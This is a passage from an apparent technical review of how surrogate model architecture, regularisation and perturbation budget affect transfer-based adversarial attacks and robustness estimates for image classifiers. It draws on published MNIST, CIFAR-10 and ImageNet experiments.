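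They also looked at whether the surrogates' gradients had the same signs as the target's, which to first order determines how strong an FGSM attack is. A chi-square test rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent for every surrogate. But the test can't be used to rank the surrogates, because its statistic was lowest for surrogate A, which transferred best, and highest for G, which transferred worst among the convolutional ones. Maps of how often the signs agreed at each pixel were more useful, because surrogates with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels where the signs frequently agreed, as the first-order theory predicts.

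### What "relatively little impact" covers

The claim covers one change of family, from convolutional to fully connected networks, because the "type" of a layer includes whether it is convolutional. All nine surrogates were neural networks, and the experiment didn't include logistic regression, SVMs or decision trees, so the claim doesn't extend to them. It also doesn't extend to vision transformers, which didn't exist yet.

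Even for fully connected surrogates, the wording is misleading when the aim is to estimate robustness. Papernot and colleagues themselves noted that removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop in transfer. They were asking whether an attacker could succeed without knowing the target's architecture, and a surrogate whose adversarial examples fool the target 43% of the time is good enough for that. An analyst who relied on the same surrogate would report 57% accuracy for a model whose accuracy falls to 24% under attacks from a better surrogate.

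The attack budget probably also narrows the differences between surrogates. At 0.4, an attack can darken a white pixel to 0.6 and lighten a black one to 0.4. At 0.5, it could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than always guessing the most common digit. As the budget rose, the transfer rates of the eight surrogates that didn't copy the target levelled off between 72% and 80%, a much narrower range than at 0.4. Papernot and colleagues took this as further evidence that architecture matters little, but surrogates are bound to have similar transfer rates near the budget at which almost any attack works.

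The choice of attack can also change which surrogate looks best. Papernot and colleagues repeated the comparison with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Perturbations of similar total size transferred at similar rates overall, but some surrogates did better with one attack and some with the other.

### Logistic regression against a convolutional target

To compare neural networks with other kinds of model, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five classifiers on the same 50,000 MNIST images:

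- a network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones
- logistic regression
- a linear SVM
- a decision tree, which applies a sequence of threshold tests to individual pixels
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image

They used each model to make adversarial images from the MNIST test set, then tested the images on all five models and on an ensemble that took a majority vote of the five. They trained every model on the true labels, so the experiment compares families without the added effect of training a surrogate on another model's outputs.

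Papernot and colleagues attacked the convolutional network, logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier using FGSM with a budget of 0.25. The SVM needed a different attack, a step along its weights, which they sized so that the average total change to an image was the same as for the other three. They couldn't do this for the decision tree, whose perturbations changed images by an average of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the other models, so a low transfer rate from the tree is weak evidence about trees in general.

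The convolutional network was the hardest of the five to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial images, depending on which model was used to make them. One of the five source models was the convolutional network itself. That result comes from a direct attack, so it doesn't show how well a matched surrogate, meaning a second convolutional network trained separately, would work.

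Images made on logistic regression fooled the other types of model more often than images made on the convolutional network did, except when the target was the convolutional network itself. Against that target they did worse than the direct attack, succeeding less than 38.27% of the time. They fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time, the decision tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%. An analyst who used only logistic regression would have put the convolutional network's accuracy under attack above 61% and the SVM's below 9%.

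This agrees with the poor transfer from linear SVMs to neural networks that Charles and colleagues later found on MNIST. The direct attack, single-step FGSM, is also a weak benchmark. It fooled the convolutional network on at most 38.27% of images, and a stronger attack would probably have fooled it on more. The gap between the logistic regression estimate and the network's worst-case accuracy may therefore be much larger than the gap between the two FGSM results.

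The paper does test matched surrogates, but under different conditions. Papernot and colleagues split the training set into five separate parts of 10,000 images and trained a network with the same convolutional design on each. FGSM images made on any one network with a budget of 0.3 fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. For five logistic regression models trained in the same way, the rates were all above 94%.

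The difference between the 49% and the logistic regression figure can't be credited to architecture alone, because the within-family test used a budget a fifth larger and targets trained on a fifth as many images. Papernot and colleagues had also chosen that budget so that the attack almost always fooled the network on which it ran. These changes matter a lot, because even a direct attack on the fully trained network at 0.25 succeeded less than 49% of the time. The paper shows that using logistic regression as a surrogate is worse than attacking the target directly, but without a test of a separately trained convolutional surrogate against the fully trained target at 0.25, it doesn't show how much of that loss a convolutional surrogate would avoid.

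### Training surrogates on the target's labels

An analyst often has no training set, and must then build the surrogate from the target's answers. Papernot and colleagues adapted their cycle of labelling, retraining and generating images to logistic regression and compared the result with a convolutional surrogate. They started with 100 MNIST test images and in each round made a new image x′ from every existing image x:

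$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_k(x)\big)$$

where F_k is the surrogate's probability for class k, the target's label for x, and λ is 0.1. The choice of new images matters. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, Papernot and colleagues reported that surrogates trained on points chosen with random Gaussian noise failed to learn from the target at all.

For logistic regression, this gradient points exactly opposite to the gradient of the loss for class k, so with ten classes it too lies in a space of at most nine dimensions. The new images therefore probably cover fewer directions than those generated with a neural surrogate. This may be one reason logistic regression stopped improving early, after about 1,600 queries.

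The set of images doubles in each round, so nine rounds take 51,200 labels and ten take 102,400. Papernot and colleagues reduced the total for ten rounds to 3,600 by extending only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. They also reversed the direction of the steps every three rounds, which helped keep pixel values within the valid range and improved label agreement in most cases. The figures below are for surrogates trained for nine rounds with this reversal but without the limit on queries.

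| Target | Agreement with convolutional surrogate | Agreement with logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Linear SVM | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.67% | 71.02% |

The logistic regression surrogate was 20 points behind when the target was convolutional. It was also five points behind when the target was logistic regression, so matching the target's family didn't give the highest label agreement in that case. When queries were limited, logistic regression beat the convolutional surrogate against the SVM, by 79.20% to 77.22%.

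The 69.20% is well below what a linear model can reach on MNIST. With the full training set, a linear SVM reaches about 92% accuracy, so it must agree with a nearly perfect classifier on about nine images in ten. Most of the shortfall from full agreement therefore comes from training the surrogate on images it helped generate, starting from only 100 real ones. Under the same procedure, SVM surrogates agreed with an SVM target on 79.80% of images, but with the convolutional and logistic regression targets on only 12%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

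Papernot and colleagues reported these agreement figures without transfer rates against the convolutional target. They used their logistic regression surrogates to attack commercial services, at least one of which ran logistic regression. The laboratory results show that logistic regression can learn a fair amount about a convolutional network from its labels, but not whether attacks built on that surrogate would fool the network.

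### Same family, different training

Two models can share an architecture family and agree on most labels while almost no attacks transfer between them. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) found such a case among linear models in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*. Training usually minimises a loss that grows with the size of an error, because a computer can reduce such a loss efficiently. The 01 loss only counts errors, so an image far on the wrong side of the boundary adds as much to the loss as one just across it. They trained linear models and small fully connected networks with each kind of loss and measured how well attacks transferred between them.

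The target in the table below is a fully connected network with 20 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way to distinguish two classes from each dataset. The figures are its accuracy. Mini ImageNet is a small subset of the ImageNet photographs.

| Model on which the attack runs | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.0625 | Mini ImageNet, ε = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
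| The target itself | 31.0% | 0.4% | 21.6% |
| Linear SVM | 40.4% | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Linear model with 01 loss | 98.5% | 86.0% | 65.0% |

On both sets of photographs, the linear SVM was as good a surrogate as the target itself, although it belongs to a different architecture family. The linear model with 01 loss has the same form as the SVM, a weighted sum of pixels, but attacks on it barely affected the target. On CIFAR-10, the two linear surrogates gave robustness estimates that differed by more than 85 points.

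The linear 01-loss model was also a poor surrogate for the SVM. On CIFAR-10, the SVM kept 76% accuracy under attacks made on the 01-loss model, but fell to 0% when attacked directly. Xue and colleagues attribute this to training, which can settle on any of many different boundaries that make almost the same number of errors. When they trained a linear 01-loss surrogate on a target's labels, it agreed with the target on most clean images but much less often on adversarial ones. The surrogate's boundary separated the classes well enough but had a different orientation from the target's.

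These results show that a linear surrogate can work well against a fully connected network in a two-class problem, but they can't be generalized to convolutional targets, which Xue and colleagues tested only once. That test used a surrogate with four blocks of convolutional layers to attack four targets that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. Two of the targets were convolutional, LeNet (an early network for digit recognition) and a simplified version of it. The other two were fully connected, one with ordinary training and one with 01 loss.

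The fully connected network with ordinary training lost much more accuracy than the convolutional networks, so the convolutional surrogate was most effective against a target from another family. This doesn't show that a cross-family surrogate is better, because only the target changed, and the fully connected network may have been easier to fool. Xue and colleagues used a fully connected surrogate against their linear and fully connected targets, but not against the convolutional networks.

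### Changing the size of a convolutional surrogate

Changing only the size of a matched surrogate can have a modest effect. In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) used AlexNet, a convolutional network, as the target. They trained two surrogates on its outputs for synthetic images, one with the AlexNet architecture and one with a smaller version called AlexNet-half. The table gives the target's accuracy under PGD.

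| Target | Accuracy on clean images | With AlexNet surrogate | With AlexNet-half surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.58% | 2.19% | 4.53% |
| AlexNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 94.49% | 38.19% | 44.21% |
| AlexNet with a defence, CIFAR-10 | 73.77% | 31.72% | 42.71% |

On CIFAR-10, using the smaller surrogate raised the estimate by about two points. The difference grew to 11 points when Nayak and colleagues protected the target with a defence that filters and reconstructs each image. Without the defence, both attacks brought the target's accuracy close to zero, so neither surrogate could do much better than the other. A small difference between surrogates can therefore mean either that the architectures are equally good or that the target was too weak for a difference to show.

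How the surrogate learned from the target could matter more than the surrogate's size. Nayak and colleagues compared three methods of copying a model without its training data. With an AlexNet surrogate, the undefended target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, ranged from 7.84% to 16.93% depending on the method. Switching the surrogate from AlexNet to AlexNet-half raised accuracy under the same attack only from 8.55% to 11.65%. Both surrogates are convolutional, so these figures don't measure the effect of using a linear or fully connected one.

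### A defence that relies on poor transfer

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, used the mismatch between model families as a defence. They trained logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and other simple models on the predictions of a convolutional network. Their simplest detector runs the network and a simple model on each image and raises an alarm if they predict different classes. This works only if an image that fools the network doesn't lead the simple model to the same wrong answer.

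The target models were convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The simple surrogates could imitate these networks on ordinary images, but their predictions differed from the networks' on most adversarial images.

This result has two weaknesses as evidence about surrogates for robustness estimates. The adversarial images were made on the convolutional network and tested on the simple model, but an analyst with a logistic regression surrogate needs them to transfer in the opposite direction. Disagreement between the models also doesn't show that the simple model resisted the attack, because it may have been fooled into a different wrong class.

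Feldsar and colleagues gave their simple models either raw pixels, hand-designed features or the convolutional network's internal activations as input. On CIFAR-10, they considered only the models that used activations because the others were too inaccurate. A logistic regression on activations reuses most of the target's own processing, and an analyst with black-box access can't build one because they can't see the activations.

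### What MNIST cannot show

The main reason not to extend the MNIST results to photographs is that pixel-based linear models have low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xue and colleagues measured the accuracy of a linear SVM on all ten classes of three datasets and got 91.7% on MNIST, 39.9% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on Mini ImageNet. The convolutional network that Feldsar and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 was 94.48% accurate. A surrogate that is right on 40% of images can agree with such a target on at most about 46% of them, even if it repeats every mistake the target makes.

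MNIST digits are also centred and scaled to the same size. A fully connected network can therefore learn which values are typical at each pixel, and it has less need for convolutional filters, which respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. In photographs, objects vary in position and size, so the difference between fully connected and convolutional gradients could be larger than it was for the nine MNIST surrogates. None of the experiments described here tests this directly.

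How well attacks transfer can depend heavily on the dataset, even when the types of model stay the same. When Xue and colleagues attacked the linear 01-loss model through the linear SVM, the target kept 8.1% accuracy on MNIST and 41.3% on CIFAR-10, while direct attacks left it with less than 1% on both. The attack budgets also differed, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference. They tested whether attacks transferred better on MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When they converted the CIFAR-10 images so that every colour value was either 0 or 1, transfer became even worse. They think it more likely that CIFAR-10 contains more outliers, which make the decision boundaries of the two types of model differ more.

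Finally, the MNIST budgets are far larger than those researchers use for colour photographs. A budget of 0.4 lets each pixel value change by up to 102 of its 255 steps, compared with 8 steps for the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The 15-point gap between convolutional and fully connected surrogates comes from the 0.4 budget alone.

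## Experiments that vary the size of the perturbation

In experiments on handwritten digits, the choice of surrogate matters most at intermediate perturbation budgets, as the first-order theory predicts. Experiments on photographs cover only a few budgets, and their results are harder to interpret because a large perturbation can damage the image itself.

### A worked example

According to the effective-budget formula, an attack through a surrogate with gradient alignment a tests the target at a budget of about aε. Suppose the target classifies every clean image correctly and the linearised distances from the images to its decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 4. The target's accuracy is then 1 − aε/4 until aε reaches 4, and zero after that. The numbers below, including the alignments, are invented.

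| ε | Direct attack (a = 1) | Matched surrogate (a = 0.5) | Cross-family surrogate (a = 0.1) | Gap between surrogates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80 |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60 |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap between the matched and cross-family surrogates is widest at ε = 8, where the matched surrogate's attack first succeeds on every image. The gap closes only at ε = 40, because the cross-family surrogate needs ten times the perturbation budget of a direct attack. At ε = 0.1, the two surrogates would differ by one point.

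Attacks from the matched surrogate transfer five times as often as those from the mismatched one at both ε = 1 (12.5% versus 2.5%) and ε = 4 (50% versus 10%), even though the gap grows from 10 to 40 percentage points. A small gap at a small budget can therefore reflect a large difference in surrogate quality, and an analyst needs enough test images to count the few successful attacks reliably.

*Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML software library, attacks a linear SVM trained on points in a plane, then tests the altered points on six kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest neighbours. The average error is 65.87%. The attack pushes every point towards one of three classes, and about a third of the points already belong to that class, so it can cause an error of at most about two thirds. The linear surrogate looks equally good for every target because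 the perturbation budget is large enough to reach that limit.

### Handwritten digits at three budgets

Demontis and colleagues tested the pattern on MNIST 8s and 9s with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 2 and 5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, these budgets would change each pixel by about 0.04, 0.07 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and trained the surrogates on 5,900 different ones without querying the targets. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

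The surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with a nonlinear kernel, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models with a squared loss) and fully connected networks with two hidden layers. Each type had one version with weak or no regularisation and one with stronger regularisation. The same ten configurations served as targets, along with two random forests, each combining the votes of 30 decision trees.

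The table gives the accuracy of one target, the regularised fully connected network. It classified 98% of clean images correctly.

| Model on which the attack runs | Alignment with target | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1 | 79% | 27% | 0% |
| Fully connected, regularised | 0.80 | 87% | 42% | 0% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 0.79 | 86% | 41% | 0% |
| Fully connected, unregularised | 0.68 | 90% | 54% | 2% |
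| Logistic regression, more regularised | 0.58 | 92% | 65% | 5% |
| Logistic regression, less regularised | 0.41 | 94% | 82% | 25% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 0.32 | 95% | 88% | 40% |

Relative to the matched network, the more regularised logistic regression overstated the target's accuracy by 5 points at ε = 1, 23 points at ε = 2 and 5 points at ε = 5. The weakly regularised SVM overstated it by 8, 46 and 40 points at the same values of ε, so a large gap remained at ε = 5. The strongly regularised SVM's estimates stayed within a point of the matched network's throughout, although it belongs to a different architecture family.

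The effective-budget formula fits some of these figures very well. The matched network at ε = 2 and the weakly regularised SVM at ε = 5 both have an effective budget of 1.6 (0.80 × 2 and 0.32 × 5), and they left the target with 42% and 40% accuracy respectively. The formula fits other figures less closely. A weakly regularised ridge classifier with an alignment of 0.24 has an effective budget of 1.2 at ε = 5 and left the target with 50% accuracy, while the more regularised logistic regression left it with 65% at nearly the same effective budget.

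Demontis and colleagues paired each of the ten surrogates with each of the ten targets that have gradients. For each of the 100 pairs, they divided the target's error under the transferred attack by its error under direct attack. At ε = 1, this ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with alignment. At ε = 5, alignment had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the surrogate's perturbations and those of a direct attack. In a parallel experiment on Android malware, where the attack added a limited number of features to each app, the correlation between alignment and the error ratio was weaker, at 0.69.

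### Simpler surrogates and the targets they suit

Stronger regularisation improved every type of surrogate. At ε = 2, the mean transfer rate over all twelve targets rose from 22% to 69% for linear SVMs, from 31% to 51% for logistic regression and from 56% to 66% for fully connected networks. To the two decimal places Demontis and colleagues report, the more regularised version did at least as well as the less regularised one against every target at all three budgets.

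Switching from a weakly to a strongly regularised SVM surrogate helped more against some targets than others. At ε = 2, it raised the transfer rate from 11% to 70% against the strongly regularised linear SVM, but only from 49% to 56% against the larger random forest.

Copying the target's settings was sometimes a poor choice. At ε = 1, a direct attack on the weakly regularised linear SVM caused a 96% error rate. Attacks made with a surrogate of the same design and regularisation, trained on different images, caused only 9%, while those made with a strongly regularised SVM caused 28%. The two weakly regularised models had an alignment of only 0.14, so even a surrogate with the same model type and settings left most of the target's weakness undetected.

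"Simpler" here means more regularised within one type of model, so it does not imply that linear models beat networks. At ε = 2, the best logistic regression surrogate had a mean transfer rate of 51%, below both networks, while the best linear SVM slightly exceeded them. Logistic regression might have done better with stronger regularisation than either of the two settings tested.

The amount of training data mattered less. Trained on a fifth of the surrogate training set (1,180 images), the strongly regularised linear SVM still had a mean transfer rate of 64% at ε = 2. The results support the predicted shape of the gap, but they don't show how large it would be for a convolutional target, because the experiment didn't include one.

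### Photographs at 4/255 and 16/255

Studies of transfer between ImageNet classifiers long used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift towards 8/255 and even 4/255 because strong attacks had made 16/255 relatively easy.

The differences among convolutional surrogates changed little when the perturbation size increased from 8/255 to 16/255. *Season* (2026) reports transfer rates averaged over eight targets and 1,024 images. With iterative FGSM with momentum, images made on DenseNet-121 succeeded 53.2% of the time at 8/255, and images made on GoogLeNet succeeded 40.8% of the time. At 16/255, the rates were 67.7% and 55.6%, so the gap went from 12.4 to 12.1 points. With a second attack, which also varies the input at random, the gap narrowed from 9.9 to 7.3 points.

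Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of budgets in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every compared model classified correctly, so transfer accuracy is 100% minus the transfer rate. The surrogate in the table is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ordinary training. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, applies transformations to the image while computing gradients.

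| Target | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 16/255 | OPS, 4/255 | OPS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 3.4% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 83.4% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.2% | 65.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 3.6% | 6.8% | 13.0% | 67.2% |
| Average | 2.8% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 71.9% |

Five other attacks designed for transfer had average transfer success rates between 17% and 51% at 16/255 and between 5% and 9% at 4/255. Nearly all the attacks, including PGD and OPS, still fooled ResNet-50 itself on more than 94% of images at 4/255, so the drop comes from weaker transfer.

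OPS fooled the convolutional target, ConvNeXt-B, 2.7 times as often as ViT-B at 4/255 and 1.3 times as often at 16/255. The ratio fell as the success rates approached their ceiling. This comparison changes the target but not the surrogate, so ConvNeXt-B may simply be a weaker model.

Wang and colleagues argue that the 16/255 protocol overstates transfer. A perturbation of that size can spoil the content that any classifier relies on, so two models may fail on the same image even if their gradients have nothing in common. They therefore treat 4/255 as the main test. They also ran targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target predicts a wrong class chosen in advance, because general damage to an image seldom produces that class. At 16/255 the average for OPS fell to 11.7%, and no other attack exceeded 1.6%. At 4/255 targeted transfer almost disappeared.

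Genuine transfer also weakens when ε shrinks, so the fall in transfer rates between budgets doesn't prove that the larger perturbations succeeded by damaging the images. In the worked example, cutting ε from 4 to 1 divides both surrogates' transfer rates by four, and the measured reduction for OPS was a factor of five. The PGD results also show that size alone doesn't ruin the images. With the same 16/255 budget, PGD fooled ResNet-50 every time but fooled the other three models on only 6.2% of images. The particular patterns that OPS produces could still damage images. But its targeted success rate is far above what random damage would achieve with about 1,000 classes, so at least some of its transfer must come from directions that the models share.

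Transfer accuracy at 16/255 is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy at that budget, even if damage to the images causes some of the failures. But a high transfer rate at 16/255 is not evidence that the surrogate closely resembles the target, or that it will give a tight estimate at 4/255.

Changing the surrogate at 16/255 had an even larger effect than changing the attack. When Wang and colleagues ran plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B, the images fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. They fooled ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional target, 68.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. An analyst would have estimated ConvNeXt-B's accuracy at 32% with the transformer surrogate and 91% with the convolutional one. The surrogates differ in training as well as family, so the result doesn't show that transformers make better surrogates.

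### Same architecture, different training

Wang and colleagues also used an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one as surrogates for each other, in attacks with a perturbation size of 4/255. PGD images made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a direct attack. In the opposite direction, the rate was 5.6%, compared with 100% for a direct attack. None of the six attacks designed for transfer exceeded 2.2% in the first direction or 6.4% in the second.

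Sharing an architecture was not enough for attacks to transfer, but architecture may still matter. The test did not include a pair of ResNet-50s trained the same way from different starting weights, so it doesn't show how much a matching architecture helps when the training also matches.

The comparison below comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture family, because all the surrogates had some form of adversarial training. The figures are transfer rates for PGD against two convolutional targets.

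| Surrogate | ResNet-50, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 16/255 | ConvNeXt-B, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 32.2% | 88.2% | 14.2% | 63.0% |
| The other convolutional network | 6.8% | 36.6% | 1.4% | 19.8% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 41.4% | 1.6% | 16.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 34.8% | 2.2% | 19.8% |

The convolutional surrogate had no consistent advantage at either budget. At 4/255, the estimates from the three surrogates for each target were within one percentage point of one another. The spread grew at 16/255 but stayed below seven points. With 500 images, sampling error is about four points either way for a rate near 40%. All three surrogates greatly overstated robustness. For ResNet-50, their estimates were about 25 points above the result of the direct attack at 4/255 and between 47 and 53 points above it at 16/255. These results correspond to the rising part of the curve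 in the worked example, where a larger budget increases a poor surrogate's error.

Wang and colleagues attribute the similar results to training. They reduced each model's gradient to one of three values at each pixel (positive, negative or close to zero) and measured the cosine between the resulting maps. The cosine was close to zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, including pairs from different architecture families.

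In their experiments with purifiers, differences in transfer rate disappeared at larger budgets. A purifier filters or reconstructs an image before passing it to a classifier. They made attacks through one surrogate purifier and tried them on eight others and on the unprotected classifier, using the same ResNet-50 throughout. The transfer rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% at 4/255 and from 97.0% to 100% at 8/255. At 16/255 they were all 100%, so a study at that budget alone would have found no difference between the defences.

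A fourfold increase in ε doesn't always make attacks transfer better, though. The same study tested a system that answers questions about pictures, using either an ordinary image encoder or one of three adversarially trained encoders. Attacks made on the ordinary encoder fooled the systems with adversarially trained encoders on at most 0.8% of inputs, both at ε = 4/255 and at ε = 16/255. Direct attacks on those systems succeeded about 13% of the time at the smaller budget and about 35% at the larger one, so this surrogate became less informative as the budget grew.

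### Random noise as a control

Surrogates may agree only because almost any change of size ε makes the target fail. To check this, the analyst adds random noise to the same test images and measures the target's accuracy again. For an ℓ∞ budget, the noise can move each pixel value up or down by ε with equal probability. Before clipping, this noise has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size as an FGSM perturbation, but it does not depend on any model.

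A random pattern's alignment with the target's gradient is close to zero, so to first order, noise should have almost no effect. Real classifiers still fail on heavy noise because it covers the details that distinguish one class from another. The surrogates' curves can therefore meet at a much smaller ε than the worked example suggests.

In an invented example, at a small budget the target is 98% accurate on noisy images, 92% accurate on images from a cross-family surrogate and 60% accurate on images from a matched one. At a large budget, these accuracies fall to 15%, 12% and 8%. The gap between the surrogates shrinks from 32 points to 4, but this is little evidence that the cross-family surrogate is adequate at the large budget, because its images lower accuracy only 3 points more than noise does. Reporting the noise result at every ε lets readers see this. If noise causes more errors than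 a surrogate does, the analyst should use the noise result instead.

The random forests tested by Demontis and colleagues show why the control is useful even at small budgets. At ε = 1, both forests misclassified between 43% and 54% of the images, whichever of the ten surrogates the attack used. One tree the researchers inspected checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere on every path through a tree. Random noise might well have done the same, but the researchers didn't test it.

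Wang and colleagues didn't report a noise result either, although their argument about 16/255 depends on how much damage an undirected change does. Charles and colleagues reported one for their MNIST tests of linear SVMs. Researchers also use noise controls outside image classification. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), a study of transfer attacks on models that classify brain recordings, lists Gaussian noise alongside the attacks it compares.

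A related check is to measure errors at ε = 0, which shows how many predictions were wrong before the attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven models on medical images at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. For the transformers, the correlation between attack success and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation was only 0.01. The models had ImageNet weights and were not trained further on the medical images, and every wrong prediction after an attack counted as a success. Many of those predictions were probably wrong before the attack, which would explain why a larger perturbation made so little difference.

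### When the ranking of two targets reverses

An analyst who compares two classifiers at a single perturbation size may pick the one that is less robust at another size. In the digit experiments, whether an unregularised fully connected network or the larger random forest appears more robust depends on both ε and the surrogate. The table gives each target's transfer accuracy.

| Surrogate | Target | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
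|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | Fully connected network | 87% | 32% | 0% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | Random forest | 47% | 44% | 25% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | Fully connected network | 97% | 88% | 29% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | Random forest | 57% | 51% | 47% |

With either surrogate, the network looks far more robust than the forest at ε = 1 and less robust at ε = 5. The forest fails on about half the images at very small ε and then declines slowly, while the network's accuracy starts high and drops sharply. At ε = 2, the two surrogates give opposite rankings of the targets. The weakly regularised SVM is less aligned with the network, so the network's accuracy starts to fall at a larger nominal budget and the curves cross at a larger one too. A poor surrogate can therefore change the ranking of two targets as well as overstate the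 accuracy of each.

A smaller reversal appears among the adversarially trained ImageNet models of Wang and colleagues. With ViT-B as the surrogate, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 7.4% of images and Swin-B on 5.4% at 4/255. At 16/255, the rates were 41.4% and 56.8%. The first difference is ten images out of 500 and could be chance, but the second is too large for that. ViT-B and Swin-B are both transformers, and the reversal may be partly because this similarity matters more at the larger budget. Direct attacks on ResNet-50 and Swin-B succeeded at almost equal rates: 32.2% and 32.4% at 4/255, and 88.2% and 92.4% at 16/255.

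Rankings also change with perturbation size when the analyst has full access to the targets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a defence that was more accurate than an adversarially trained model at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget of AutoAttack beyond its usual setting. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2 budgets, and on ImageNet all ten models moved at least two places under ℓ∞ budgets. They recommend comparing whole curves of accuracy against ε. However, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences, 12 of which contained results for only one budget.

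## Large pairwise comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers

In the best-controlled comparison described here, surrogates from the target's architecture family had only a small advantage. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested 60 classifiers that detect faked images of faces. With pretraining and training data held fixed, attacks transferred four to seven percentage points more often within a family than between families. Surrogates with the target's exact network design had an advantage of 13 to 22 points. Earlier comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers found wider gaps, but their models also differed in pretraining, size and accuracy.

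### How to read a transfer matrix

These studies use every model as both surrogate and target. The results for n models form an n × n table of transfer rates, with one row per surrogate and one column per target. The diagonal usually holds direct attacks. The other cells fall into four blocks: convolutional to convolutional, transformer to transformer, convolutional to transformer, and transformer to convolutional.

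An analyst with a convolutional target should compare cells in the same column, where the target is fixed and only the surrogate changes. Moving along a row changes the target instead, and some targets are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attack uses. A simple model separates these effects:

$$t_{ij} = s_i + v_j + c_{ij}$$

Here t is the transfer rate from surrogate i to target j, s is the general strength of the surrogate, v is the general vulnerability of the target, and c is the extra transfer due to the match between the two. A benefit from matching families would appear in c. But a tight robustness estimate requires the largest s + c, so a strong surrogate from the other family can be better than a weak one from the target's own.

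### Matrices from 2021 and 2023

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared vision transformers (ViT), conventional convolutional networks (ResNet) and Big Transfer models (BiT). The BiT models are also convolutional but, like the transformers, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs. For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three attacks and kept the highest transfer rate. The ℓ∞ perturbation limit was about 16/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

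The table gives the column for one convolutional target, ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A direct PGD attack reduced this model's accuracy to zero.

| Surrogate | Family | Surrogate's clean accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 77.0% | 89.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | Transformer | 80.3% | 44.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | Transformer | 82.0% | 43.7% |
| ViT-L-16 with larger input images | Transformer | 85.4% | 28.4% |
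| BiT-50x1 | Convolutional | 79.9% | 24.7% |
| BiT-152x4 | Convolutional | 85.3% | 15.1% |

ResNet-152, a deeper version of the target ResNet-50, was by far the best surrogate, but the two other convolutional surrogates were the worst. An analyst who chose BiT-152x4 because it is convolutional would have estimated ResNet-50's accuracy under attack at 85%, compared with 56% with the smaller transformers and 11% with ResNet-152.

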